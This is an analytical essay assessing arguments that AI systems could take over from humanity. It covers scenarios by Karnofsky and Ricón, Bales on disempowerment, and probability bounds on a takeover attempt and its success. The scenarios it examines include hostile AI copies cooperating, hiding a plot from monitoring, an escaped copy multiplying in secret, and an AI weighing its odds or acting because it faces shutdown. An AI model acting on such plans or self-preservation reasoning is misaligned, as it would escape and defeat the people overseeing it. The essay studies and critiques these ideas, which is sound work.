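The modest scenarios also give a lower bound on what a stronger AI could do. An AI of ordinary competence could carry out the plans they describe, such as Karnofsky's AI headquarters and Ricón's unwitting hired helpers, and a stronger AI could fall back on them if it found nothing better. They don't predict what it would do. Ricón discusses this under Yudkowsky's term "Vingean uncertainty", which means being fairly sure that a very intelligent system will reach its goal while having little idea how. The standard example is AlphaGo, which will beat you at the board game go, sometimes with moves that make no sense even to a grandmaster. Ricón thinks the details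 of an AI's plans would be alien to us but that we could foresee the main steps: it would gather resources, protect itself, and eventually need some way to give orders to people or to build robots. So a defence that blocks every method in the modest scenarios would be worth having, though it might not stop a stronger AI.

### Severity

Showing that AI systems could gain a great deal of power doesn't show what people would lose. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales assumes that AI systems seek and gain substantial power, and works out what follows for people. He separates "power-over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, from "power-to", the ability to get things done. When someone gains illegitimate power over you, you lose by definition. But someone can gain power-to without others losing it. For example, a researcher who finds a cure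 for cancer may become rich and influential, while millions of others gain health and with it more ability to live as they wish.

In Karnofsky's argument, AI copies build up a "virtual economy" as big as the human one. This is power-to, and by itself it takes nothing away from anyone. The copies' wealth is a threat only because he stipulates that they are hostile.

Bales then distinguishes three ways in which people could be worse off:

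- **Domination** is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who directs a consenting team for its own good has power over the players without dominating them.
- **Incapacitation** is the loss of people's ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and friends.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops.

An AI could disempower people in some ways without doing so in others. An AI that became rich and hired people could direct a great deal of human labour without making daily life much worse, and it might be able to remove humanity as a threat by restricting a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. What happens also depends on the scope of the AI's goals. A trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, has an incentive to control everything, whereas one whose goal is to give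 good advice on a single trade in the next minute does not. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting such empowerment is speculative.

A takeover that humans cannot reverse always disenfranchises them, but the modest argument doesn't establish that the outcome would be any worse than that. Karnofsky's word "defeat" covers everything from extinction to forcible containment. It isn't clear that a stronger AI would treat us worse. An AI that no longer needs human workers has lost a reason to keep them alive, but it may also have less reason to bother with people at all.

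The requirement that humans cannot reverse the outcome also makes success harder. A coalition of human-level AIs that seized power and lost it ten years later would not have taken over, so any estimate of its chances has to account for whether it could keep power.

### From human level upwards

The feeling that the modest case is conservative comes mainly from an *a fortiori* step: if human-level AI could win, more capable AI surely could. To state it exactly, let p(c) be the chance that AI systems of ability c succeed in a takeover if they try. Suppose that p never falls as ability rises:

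if c₂ ≥ c₁, then p(c₂) ≥ p(c₁).

If the chance of success p(c) is monotonic, meaning it never falls as ability c rises, then p(c) ≥ p(h) for every ability c at or above human level h. Someone who accepts a 50 percent chance of success at human level must therefore accept at least 50 percent for anything stronger. So a reader can accept the human-level case without deciding how capable AI will eventually become.

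The *a fortiori* step assumes less than the usual argument for an intelligence explosion, which often relies on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that more intelligence brings proportionally more ability to design intelligent systems. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of two arguments for catastrophic risk, point out that proportions only make sense if we can multiply amounts of intelligence. Perhaps we can only rank them, and say that one system is more intelligent than another but not that it is 1.3 times as intelligent. A ranking is enough for the *a fortiori* step, but it has to cover every ability that matters. If a system is better than a person at planning but worse at deceiving people, neither ranks higher, and we can't use the step to compare them.

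The condition is plausible because a stronger system can copy a weaker one. A more capable AI could follow any plan a human-level AI could, and would depart from it only if it saw an improvement. Ricón relies on this when he says that the risk without exotic abilities is smaller than the risk with them. More ability need not help much, though. Grace uses the term "headroom" for the room to improve on human performance. Tic-tac-toe has none, and long-range weather forecasting perhaps has little. If a takeover depended on tasks like these, p would stay flat as ability increased, which would still satisfy the condition.

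But the copying argument requires everything else to stay the same, and some things probably wouldn't.

### When more ability might not help

Defenders may improve too. Grace calls human-level capability "a moving target", because AI systems would compete with people who have the latest AI tools. She writes that an AI artist working on its own initiative would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using the image generators of late 2022.

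A toy model shows how this affects the *a fortiori* step. Suppose the attackers have strength A, the defenders have strength D, and the attackers' chance of success is A ÷ (A + D). The figures below are invented.

| | Attackers' strength | Defenders' strength | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AIs attack | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Stronger AIs attack, defenders unchanged | 100 | 30 | 77% |
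| Stronger AIs attack, defenders have better AI too | 100 | 500 | 17% |

If defenders' abilities stay fixed, p rises with the AI's ability, as the argument requires. If defenders gain more from better AI than attackers do, p falls, and the estimate for human-level AI is no longer a lower bound for more capable AI. It is hard to know which will happen. Bales expects people to retaliate against an aggressive AI with whatever AI systems they still control, and he thinks even less sophisticated systems might narrow the gap. If several powerful systems exist and none dominates, people might ally with some against the others. Ricón's case for ordinary defences also relies on the idea that the odds in such a contest "are not fixed".

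On Cold Takes, Karnofsky stipulates that AI systems cooperate across the world, which removes this problem. Defenders would then get little help from better AI, and p would rise with ability as required. The assumption that helps human-level AIs win therefore also extends the result to stronger systems. But an attempt now requires cooperation between systems built by rival companies and governments, which is less likely than an attempt by one system.

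An AI's access may also change as it becomes more capable. Grace argues that an AI's power would depend on what society allows it to do, just as a person's power depends on being employed, listened to or elected. People might give a competent remote worker an email account and a budget without much thought, but keep a visibly superhuman system under guard. In that case the weaker system might have a better chance of taking over. But people might instead give more control to more capable systems because they are more useful, as Bales and colleagues expect, mentioning that militaries might give AI control of drones. Competition makes this seem more likely, though a serious accident could reverse it.

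Weaker AIs would probably also have to coordinate more copies, in more places, for longer, and each of these gives people more chances to notice. Suppose AI copies have to hide a plot at fifty companies for two years, and each company has an independent 1 percent chance per year of discovering it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A stronger AI that needed five companies for one year would stay hidden with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent. In reality, the companies' chances of discovery would not be independent, since one discovery could alert all the others, or one flaw in the monitoring software could hide the plot from all of them.

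The need to coordinate lowers p at human level. Taken alone, this makes it safer to infer that p is at least as high for a superintelligence, but it also makes the lower bound weaker. The inference fails if the two cases involve different kinds of attempt. If p(h) is 80 percent assuming that nearly all the world's AIs join in, then 80 percent is not a lower bound for a superintelligence that tries alone while other AIs help to stop it, because many millions of allies may be worth more than a large gain in intelligence.

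### The chance that AIs try

Even a perfectly sound estimate of p(h) is conditional on an attempt. To get a floor for the probability of takeover itself, a reader has to multiply. A successful attempt by human-level AIs is one way for a takeover to happen, so

P(takeover) ≥ P(human-level AIs try) × p(h).

This follows from the rules of probability and doesn't depend on how p behaves above human level. If p is monotonic, the floor can be higher. Count only the first attempt, so that no case appears twice, and let the AIs that make it have any ability from human level up. Each such attempt succeeds with probability at least p(h), which gives

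P(takeover) ≥ P(AIs of human level or above try) × p(h).

So the *a fortiori* step lets the reader also count attempts by stronger AIs. This matters a lot to anyone who expects AI to stay at human level only briefly.

This example splits the attempt into three parts: human-level AI exists in large numbers, it wants control, and systems from different developers cooperate. Each part's probability assumes that the earlier parts have happened. The figures are again invented, and the first reader doubts the capability premise.

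| Reader | AI exists | Wants control | Joins forces | Chance of an attempt | p(h) | Floor for P(takeover) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that AI could win | 90% | 10% | 5% | 0.45% | 10% | 0.045% |
| Convinced by Karnofsky | 90% | 10% | 5% | 0.45% | 80% | 0.36% |
| Certain that AI would win | 90% | 10% | 5% | 0.45% | 100% | 0.45% |
| Convinced, and expects AIs to join forces half the time | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% | 80% | 3.6% |

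Convincing the doubter about the fight raises the lower bound eightfold, but no further proof about the fight could raise it above 0.45 percent. A different view of coordination raises it tenfold.

Someone who accepts these figures might still think takeover much more likely than 0.36 percent, because superintelligence might arrive or because people might lose control without any AI trying to take it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a paper that forecasts the second possibility, which neither formula includes. The paper argues that people could lose their influence simply because machines outcompete them as workers, decision-makers and even companions, with no coordinated power-seeking.

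Thorstad has given the fullest recent reasons to make the attempt term small. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes apart the idea that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek power, which writers call instrumental convergence. He separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization**: certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
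- **Goal Pursuit**: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit**: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Most people accept Goal Realization, and Thorstad thinks writers often slide from it to the stronger claims. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. For a takeover to happen, an AI must want power and also be willing to disempower humanity to get it.

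He adds that the well-known examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems, such as an agent that collected keys when it should have opened chests. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. Its refusal is weak evidence about what an AI would do on a long task with real power, but his point about the three claims doesn't depend on it.

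The weak-assumption argument needs many systems to turn hostile together, because human-level AIs would have to combine to take over. If one superintelligence could take over, a single hostile system would be enough. Suppose twenty developers each run an AI population that has a 10 percent chance of being hostile, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is hostile is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, but the chance that at least ten are hostile is about 7 in a million. If all twenty developers trained their systems so similarly that either all are hostile or none are, the chance that at least ten are hostile is 10 percent. Karnofsky's remark that similar training might produce similar goals therefore matters far more to his version of the argument than to Bostrom's.

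An AI's decision to try may also depend on its chances. Suppose it values success at W, failure at F and carrying on as before at S. It gains by trying only if

p × W + (1 − p) × F > S, which means p > (S − F) ÷ (W − F).

An AI system that valued a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and the status quo at 60 would try only if it put its chances of success above 60 percent. A human-level system that correctly put them at 40 percent would wait or never try. So an argument that human-level AI has only a fair chance of winning is also a reason for it not to attempt a takeover. Bales similarly compares AI systems to nations, which often trade for what they could try to take by force, because war harms even the winner. But systems might misjudge their chances, or have nothing to lose because people are about to shut them down.

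Ability affects motive in another way too. Bales thinks AI systems would seek power over people mainly to use their labour and to stop them from interfering. A weak AI can't get that power, and a very strong one might not want it, because it would have little to gain from our work and little to fear from us. In between there may be a "Goldilocks zone", where AI is strong enough to dominate people and still has a reason to. Bales isn't sure the zone exists, because any AI strong enough to dominate us might no longer need to. A very strong AI could also harm people simply by changing the world. If the zone does exist, the chance of an attempt could fall as ability grows even while the chance of success rises, so nobody could apply a figure for P(takeover) at human level to more capable AI.

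### What dropping a premise costs

Fewer premises are safer only if the conclusion still follows from them. For any set of premises,

P(conclusion) ≥ P(all premises true) × P(conclusion, given the premises).

If the argument is deductively valid, the last term is 1. Removing a premise never lowers the first term on the right, but it may turn a valid argument into one whose conclusion only seems likely. leplen's rule about burdensome details applies only to the first term.

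Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will become superintelligent, a 40 percent chance that it will reach human level and stop there, and a 30 percent chance of neither. Suppose also that an attempted takeover would succeed 95 percent of the time with superintelligence and 30 percent of the time with human-level AI. Leaving aside whether the AIs would try, the argument from superintelligence gives 0.3 × 0.95 = 28.5 percent. Assuming only "at least human-level AI" raises the probability of the premise to 70 percent, but multiplying that by the 30 percent success rate for human-level AI gives only 21 percent. Adding the two cases separately gives (0.3 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 40.5 percent, so the more modest argument contributes an extra 12 percentage points.

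In their review, Bales and colleagues show which premise has to take the place of the one that drops out. They treat the "Problem of Power-Seeking" as one argument and the "Singularity Hypothesis", the claim that human-level AI will set off rapid recursive improvement, as another. The singularity would be one reason to expect AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous, but the case for worrying about power-seeking doesn't need it. They give three reasons why AI systems that seek power might get it:

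- **Supercapability**, or far greater skill than people have at tasks that bring power.
- **Supernumerosity**, the large population that cheap copying makes possible. They cite Karnofsky here, and add the condition "if these systems cooperated".
- **Voluntary handover**, in which people give up control because AI systems are useful.

This argument assumes cooperation where the older one assumed superintelligence, so it is no more convincing to a reader who finds worldwide cooperation between AIs unbelievable. The handover argument needs neither assumption, but it does require people to be careless or to face strong competition, which many readers will find easy to believe. Bales and colleagues advise reading all these arguments as making a plausible case, not as proofs. They also report that opinions range from regarding extinction as the default outcome of advanced AI to doubting that the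 risk deserves much attention.

The six premises of Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) show how much of the usual case lies outside the contest between AIs and people. The first three are that by 2070 it will be feasible to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to do so, and that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. The last three are that some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people, that their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and Bales and colleagues put his overall estimate at more than 10 percent.

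The modest argument affects two of the six premises. It lowers the level of capability that counts as "powerful" in the premise about feasibility, and it supports the premise that the problem will grow until people have lost all power. The other four premises remain as uncertain as before.

Dropping premises can also conceal a gap in the logic. In a paper in *Ratio*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon examined an argument with only two main premises. According to *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a LessWrong post about the paper, the first is that superintelligence is possible and would escape human control, and the second is that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Bales and colleagues report Müller and Cannon's reply that the second premise may be true if intelligence means skill at achieving goals, but that only an AI that can also reflect on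 its goals would threaten humanity. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, and its conclusion doesn't follow. Bales and colleagues doubt this reply, since people with general intelligence have threatened large parts of humanity without rethinking their aims.

The modest argument also depends on an ambiguous word, "could". If "AI could defeat us" means that AI would win if it tried, then p(h) is close to 1, but Karnofsky's scenarios don't establish that. If it means that AI would have some real chance of winning, the scenarios support it quite well, but then p(h) might be 5 percent. Karnofsky writes that an attack "could succeed" and doesn't give a number, so each reader has to supply one.

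### Which versions hold up

Karnofsky's version gives a good lower bound on AIs' ability to take over if readers accept that the AI population rivals humanity's and that AIs from different developers cooperate. Under those assumptions, the inference to stronger AI is also sound. His version gives a useful lower bound on the probability of takeover only for readers who think such cooperation fairly likely. His more cautious scenario, in which one escaped copy multiplies in secret, makes an attempt much easier to imagine because a single bad system is enough. But the copy would have to build up its numbers while most other AIs still worked for people, so readers can't assume the high chance of success from the scenario in which nearly all AIs are allies.

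Ricón's version assumes a much faster and better planner, so it sets a higher bound on the ability needed for takeover than Karnofsky's does and supports no conclusion about a human-level worker. But it needs no alliance, because one such system in the wrong hands would be enough, and Bales and colleagues note that people might give an AI power-seeking goals on purpose. The attempt term is therefore easier to defend, though Ricón hopes society can become harder to attack, in which case p could fall as defences improve.

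"Stuxnet, not Skynet" still assumes superintelligence, so it doesn't lower the ability a takeover requires or reduce the number of doubtful premises about AI progress. Its claim about methods holds, because a superintelligence that could win with drones and computer viruses wouldn't need nanotechnology.

Amodei's estimate of "a fairly good shot" is for his country of geniuses. If p rises with ability, the estimate is also a lower bound for stronger AI, but not for weaker AI. Someone who expects progress to stop near human level therefore gets no lower bound from it for the AI they expect.

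## The charge that it is a motte-and-bailey

A sound argument for a modest claim can still mislead people if the writer goes on to talk as though it had established a stronger one. Suppose Karnofsky convinces a sceptic that a vast population of human-level AIs could defeat humanity, and the sceptic then hears that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. The sceptic accepted only the first claim but now seems to be expected to accept the second. Philosophers call this pattern a motte-and-bailey, and an argument promoted for its modest assumptions is an obvious candidate for the charge.

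### What a critic has to show

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term in a 2005 paper attacking postmodernism. A motte-and-bailey castle had a stone tower on a mound, the motte, surrounded by pleasant land, the bailey. People preferred to live in the bailey but couldn't hold it against a serious attack, so they retreated to the dark, damp tower until the attackers gave up, then went back down. In Shackel's analogy, the bailey is a claim that people want to make but can defend only weakly, and the motte is one that they can defend easily but don't much want. In a passage reproduced in Quotables' *Motte bailey argumentative definitions* (2018), he says that such a doctrine survives by "systematic vacillation" between the two.

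Scott Alexander, who helped popularise the idea, gives an example in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). Postmodernists sometimes say that reality is socially constructed. In one sense this is plainly true, since people see the world through their culture's categories, so one culture may call a bluish green "blue" where another calls it "green". Someone could defend the slogan that way and then use it to suggest that there are no facts about the world.

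Shackel returned to the subject in 2014 on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre because people had started calling the motte-and-bailey a fallacy. He wrote that, strictly, it isn't one, since a fallacy is a bad argument and a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a set of claims. The fallacy is offering arguments for the motte as if they supported the bailey, or, most crudely, arguing "Motte, therefore Bailey". He added that some people do this by using one word in two senses, but not everyone does. He called a sentence with a trivial true meaning and an exciting false one a "Troll's Truism".

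So to convict a speaker, a critic has to show that

1. the speaker defends an easy claim when someone challenges them,
2. the speaker asserts or relies on a harder claim at other times, and
3. the speaker moves between them, using the defence of the easy claim as cover for the harder one.

Movement between the claims is the hardest of these to show. There is nothing wrong with believing both claims. A doctor may hold that smoking shortens lives and also that a particular smoker's cough is probably cancer. If a colleague doubts the diagnosis, she does what Shackel describes if she answers with statistics about smoking, but not if she answers with the patient's scan. Shackel's definition also suggests a check. The motte is supposed to be a claim the speaker doesn't want to settle for, so a speaker who would be content for listeners to accept only that claim isn't using it as a refuge.

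The charge is harder to apply to a group, because some members may advance the bailey while others, perhaps more careful, defend the motte. No single person has then argued badly, but Shackel thinks critics can still fairly make the charge against people who say they adhere to the shared doctrine.

### Who has made the charge

Nobody appears to have made this charge in print against the weak-assumption argument itself, though people have made it against related arguments, mostly on LessWrong and social media. The academic paper *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* reconstructs three sceptical arguments from public debate, and this charge isn't among them.

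*AI Doomerism in 1879* is a post about a George Eliot chapter whose narrator imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves and drive humanity out. In the comments, someone whom others call Matthew distinguished the claim that advanced AI could be dangerous, which he thought modest and hard to dispute, from the claim that doom is likely, which he thought needed much more evidence. He argued that if people in the nineteenth century could already have given the core reasons for expecting doom, then the technical details of present systems probably aren't what convinces anyone. An opponent found this baffling. He replied that anyone could have thought early on of smarter machines displacing us, and that knowledge of modern systems only changes how probable it looks. He also asked Matthew to name the people and public statements he was criticising. That was a fair request, because the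 charge is that particular people shift between claims.

Dean W. Ball, who writes on AI policy, made a similar complaint about the Superintelligence Statement, a short 2025 public appeal against building superintelligence before people can do it safely. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a LessWrong post, quotes him and raises the same worry about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Neither the appeal nor the book argues from modest abilities, so a critic making the charge against Karnofsky or Ricón would have to draw on their own essays, which offer some support for it.

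Such a critic might say that advocates get people to accept a premise of human-level AI, then tell stories about AI far beyond any human, and that they set aside one runaway feedback loop only to bring in another. The critic might add that advocates show that AI could win but then behave as if it will, and that they establish a loss of control while letting readers infer extinction. When challenged, on this account, they point to their careful wording, which most readers have forgotten by then.

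The charge has a weakness. A motte is normally a weaker version of the bailey, but Karnofsky makes a bolder claim than Bostrom about the contest, because he says that AI needs less ability to win. Someone can easily think that a superintelligence would crush us and that several hundred million remote workers wouldn't. If the chance of success never falls as ability rises, a writer who puts it high at human level must put it high for superintelligence too, but the reverse doesn't hold. Retreating to Karnofsky's version means giving up some doubtful forecasts about AI progress but having to defend a much harder account of how AI would win.

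### What "human-level" carries with it

Karnofsky's AI can do roughly the same intellectual work as a person at a computer, which makes it sound like an ordinary colleague. But when he describes on Cold Takes what its copies might do, he gives them skills like those of scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. A system whose copies can do any of these jobs has a broader range of professional skills than almost any person, and people can't copy themselves. Ricón's AI also thinks 100 times faster than people do and starts out remembering all public information.

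The critic can appeal to Bostrom. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes his definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and lists the three types he discusses: speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective one consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. Only a quality superintelligence is cleverer than people in the everyday sense. By this classification, Ricón's company of fast thinkers is a speed superintelligence, and Karnofsky's population may well be a collective one. The modest essays would then have dropped only quality superintelligence, and Ricón may not have dropped even that, since he keeps a superhuman planner.

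Writers also use the labels differently. Grace calls a system superhuman if it is somewhat more capable than the most capable human. An AI that slightly outdid the best scientist, the best engineer and the best trader would meet her definition, but a reader of Karnofsky might still consider it human-level.

Karnofsky and Ricón can both reply that they hid nothing. Karnofsky openly calculates the number of copies and rests his case on it, and Ricón's introduction on Nintil lists the AI advantages he keeps in his argument. Copying isn't speculative, since software can be copied perfectly. Anyone who accepts that one digital worker is possible has to accept that a great many are possible if the hardware exists.

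This reply works better for copying and memory than for planning. Ricón doubts that any intelligence could predict society far ahead, yet he defines his system as having a much more accurate picture of the world than people have. He jokingly tells readers who want to pick holes in the definition to keep reading, but a sceptic should examine it closely, because it contains most of what makes the system dangerous. His scenario has no nanobots, but someone who doubts that planning scales so well has as much reason to stop at this definition as leplen's physicists had to stop at nanotechnology.

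The phrase "human-level" can mislead because it is true of each worker but not of the whole workforce. In Shackel's terms, it could serve as a Troll's Truism. The essays don't use it that way, but a reader who meets only the phrase in someone else's summary could still be misled.

### A loop in the number of AIs

Karnofsky sets aside the possibility of machines that make themselves ever smarter, but he says that research on computing efficiency by the AI copies in his scenario "could lead to a feedback loop and explosive growth in the number of AIs". The critic will say that this is recursive self-improvement under another name.

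Whether AI research done by AIs counts as recursive self-improvement depends on how fast the research gets harder. Suppose the hardware stays fixed, so that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the hardware can run. If the next doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last, the larger workforce finishes it in the same time. If it takes less than twice as much, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which fits the definition of recursive self-improvement. If it takes more than twice as much, growth slows down.

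The table starts from 7 million digital workers, Epoch AI's central estimate of how many OpenAI's hardware for serving users could support in 2025. Ten doublings would bring that to about 7 billion, more than the world's working-age population of 5 billion. The six months given for the first doubling is an invented figure.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
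|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times as much | 20 percent shorter each time | a little over 2 years |
| 2 times as much | Always six months | 5 years |
| 2.5 times as much | 25 percent longer each time | about 16½ years |

Only the top row is a runaway loop. In the bottom row, people have well over a decade to notice what is happening, so a secret build-up is hard to believe. The critic is therefore right that the loop matters.

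Karnofsky has a good answer, which is that he doesn't need it. His copies can also earn money and buy hardware. And Emberson and Roodman found that the price of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen about 13-fold a year. If that continued, a developer with a constant budget could run 1,000 times as many copies after about two years and eight months, even if the AIs did none of the research. That is a big assumption, but it extrapolates ordinary progress, and it gives about the same population as the top row. Karnofsky also never promised an argument without loops. He said that the danger doesn't rely on superintelligence, and in his version what grows is the number of workers.

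New weapons return in the same way. Karnofsky's appendix mentions "extremely powerful weapons (e.g., bioweapons)" as one thing the AIs might research and deploy. His heading for the usual argument named both superintelligence and advanced technology, but the heading for his alternative names only "superintelligence". He never gave up advanced weapons, as a careful reader can see, but a hasty reader could easily suppose that he had. The point doesn't apply to Ricón, who does give them up: his AI has only weapons that today's engineers would recognise.

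### Confidence, urgency and policy

Many people who fear superintelligence think it would almost certainly win if it tried to take over. Scenarios that don't assume superintelligence support the much weaker claim that AI could win. A writer might establish this weaker claim and then continue with the confidence or alarm that the stronger one would justify.

Karnofsky writes that he moved from helping people in poor countries to working on speculative future technologies because the stakes are so high. He adds that he would probably have stayed in his earlier work if AI's worst effects were unemployment or propaganda. The critic can fairly ask whether an argument that AI could take over is enough to justify that choice, or whether Karnofsky's urgency comes from Bostrom's argument instead.

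A low probability of takeover can justify planning a career around the risk if the outcome is bad enough. In the worked example above, a reader who accepted Karnofsky's argument about the fight but thought AIs unlikely to join forces got a lower bound of 0.36 percent on the probability of takeover. If a takeover killed all 8 billion people, that would come to about 29 million deaths in expectation, which is more than enough to plan a career around. Müller and Cannon, who reject the usual argument for existential risk, similarly argue that discussing the risk from superintelligence makes sense even for people who think superintelligence very unlikely, because catastrophic risks combine enormous damage with a very low probability. But the calculation assumes that a takeover kills everyone, and the modest argument doesn't show that.

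A small chance of a large loss can justify urgency, but it wouldn't have justified Karnofsky in writing that AI would defeat us. He writes "could" throughout. He also puts the case for superintelligence first and tells readers who already accept it that they may skip the rest, which makes his own case an "even if" argument. A defence lawyer can argue that her client was elsewhere, and that even if he was there, he acted in self-defence. Nobody accuses her of retreating, because she has put both stories before the court and doesn't offer self-defence as evidence of the alibi. By saying "even if", a speaker warns the audience that he may believe more than the argument establishes.

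The charge is more plausible for policy, because the two versions recommend different things. Ricón's remedies, such as better cybersecurity, make sense only if defenders have a chance, while someone who expects a superintelligence to beat every defence will want nobody to build one. Ricón also has a reason for his remedies that doesn't depend on hostile AI. If a rogue system could easily take over, a small group with an obedient system could do it too.

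A campaigner might hand out Karnofsky's essay, win agreement that even human-level AI is dangerous, and then ask for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. That agreement supports the ban to some extent, since a stronger AI would probably be at least as dangerous, but it doesn't show that defences are hopeless or that a ban is better than Ricón's measures. A campaigner who answers doubts on those points by going back to the essay is arguing "Motte, therefore Bailey".

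### Extinction and loss of control

A reader can come away from an argument about losing control believing that everyone will die. Vladimir Nesov's post *Levels of Doom* distinguishes extinction from disempowerment, and both from what he calls eutopia, a good future in which people also keep real influence. He thinks the word "doom" is ambiguous between extinction and disempowerment, and also about when to judge the outcome. "Disempowerment" is especially unclear because some people hear it as a polite word for extinction, while others feel that they already have little power and are doing fine.

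Nesov describes the resulting motte-and-bailey himself. Someone worried about extinction may frame their argument as one about existential risk, meaning disempowerment or worse. The wider claim is easier to defend, but it isn't what the speaker cares about most. He sees the same habit in people who want superintelligence to succeed humanity for its own sake but talk in public about abundance and stability.

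Why the wider claim is safer follows from the definitions. Among the possible results of a takeover,

P(everyone dies) ≤ P(people are killed, enslaved or forcibly contained) ≤ P(humans lose control for good).

Karnofsky's word "defeat" refers to the middle term, which excludes people living comfortably under machine rule. His scenarios support "defeat" about equally well whichever of its three forms it takes, so they don't show how likely extinction is. Ricón avoids this problem by stipulating a destructive goal, so extinction is clearly an assumption in his essay, not a finding.

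Defenders of the extinction claim also have a reply. Nesov thinks that many of Yudkowsky's arguments would survive if some AIs cared about humanity just enough to preserve it in some form, and that the arguments would then support near-certain disempowerment. An objection that works only against extinction therefore misses the point if disempowerment is about as bad. This reply is fair, but the person making the argument has to say which outcome they mean and why it is bad. Someone who feels disempowered and content won't consider disempowerment a disaster merely because it is likely. For this reason, Nesov likes that campaigners against "everyone dying" focus on extinction, a word that is hard to stretch to cover other outcomes.

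### Two notions of intelligence

The closest thing to this charge in the academic literature is Müller and Cannon's objection that the usual strong-assumption argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They accept both of its premises, that we would lose control to a superintelligence and that almost any intelligence can go with almost any goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. But in their view the first premise is about general intelligence, like ours but more of it, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that somebody has given the AI.

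Müller and Cannon then apply each meaning of intelligence throughout the argument. With general intelligence, they think the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a mind far beyond ours should be able to do so too. With instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes doubtful. A chess program plays better than any human but threatens nobody, because it never considers anything outside the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it needs electricity, or that killing its opponents would help it win. But if it can think that far beyond the game, they see no reason why it wouldn't also consider whether winning is worth it.

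They illustrate this with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo. Under the usual argument, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", a distinction they consider arbitrary. They also look at two ways of repairing the argument. One is to say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. The other is to say that an AI might see what is right and feel no motivation to do it. They reply that nobody making the argument has stated or defended the first assumption, and that insight without motivation raises hard questions of its own.

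Readers on LessWrong objected when Müller and Cannon's paper was discussed in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*. One replied that the orthogonality thesis concerns goals, not beliefs about ethics, so a system could know that making paperclips was wrong and still make them. Another imagined that every real person is locked in a secret prison and will go free only if white wins a certain game of Go. With the same intelligence but higher stakes, a decent, reflective person would bribe, lie and take over the simulated world around them to make sure white won. A third argued that Hitler, a mathematician pursuing Fermat's last theorem and a Buddhist seeking nirvana all have general intelligence but stable, very different goals. Müller and Cannon answered that they were only testing the best argument for existential risk, not trying to prove that there is no such risk. They also accepted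 that the argument might not need the premise that a superintelligence would definitely escape control.

*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* reports a similar complaint from Grace about "goal-directed", which can mean relentlessly pursuing one quantity or something weaker that is still useful to employers. In both cases the critic thinks that one word is used in two senses, which can be an honest mistake. Neither complaint establishes a motte-and-bailey, because neither shows anyone retreating under pressure to the meaning that is easier to defend and returning to the other one afterwards.

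Karnofsky avoids the problem when he discusses whether AIs could win a fight against humanity, because he stipulates that they are hostile and so needs no claim about how goals relate to intelligence. The problem returns when we ask how likely hostile AIs are. His remote worker has general intelligence by design, so on Müller and Cannon's view it should be able to reconsider overthrowing humanity. But the objection is weaker at human level than above it. We can only guess at the moral insight of a superintelligence, whereas we know that many people with ordinary human intelligence have had appalling aims.

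Müller and Cannon end up near Ricón's position. They write that if the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the real problem is highly capable instrumental AI that could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. Ricón says his system doesn't have to be fully general, and he deliberately gives it a destructive goal.

### Three verdicts

Karnofsky defends an easier claim about AI progress and also thinks the superintelligence argument has force, so the first two parts of the test might apply to him. But he doesn't switch between the two claims. On Cold Takes he lays out the strong case, says the danger doesn't depend on it, lists his assumptions and argues from them. He also seems content with the easier claim, since he says "most of what we need to know" is that a hostile population of human-like workers could rival ours. He comes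 closest to switching when he tells readers that anyone who accepts the capability premise should already worry, before he asks why an AI would attack. His argument for moving from "could" to "worry" is very short, but he makes the move openly and gives his reason, so the charge doesn't hold against him. The essay's title is the part most likely to mislead, because it leaves out every condition.

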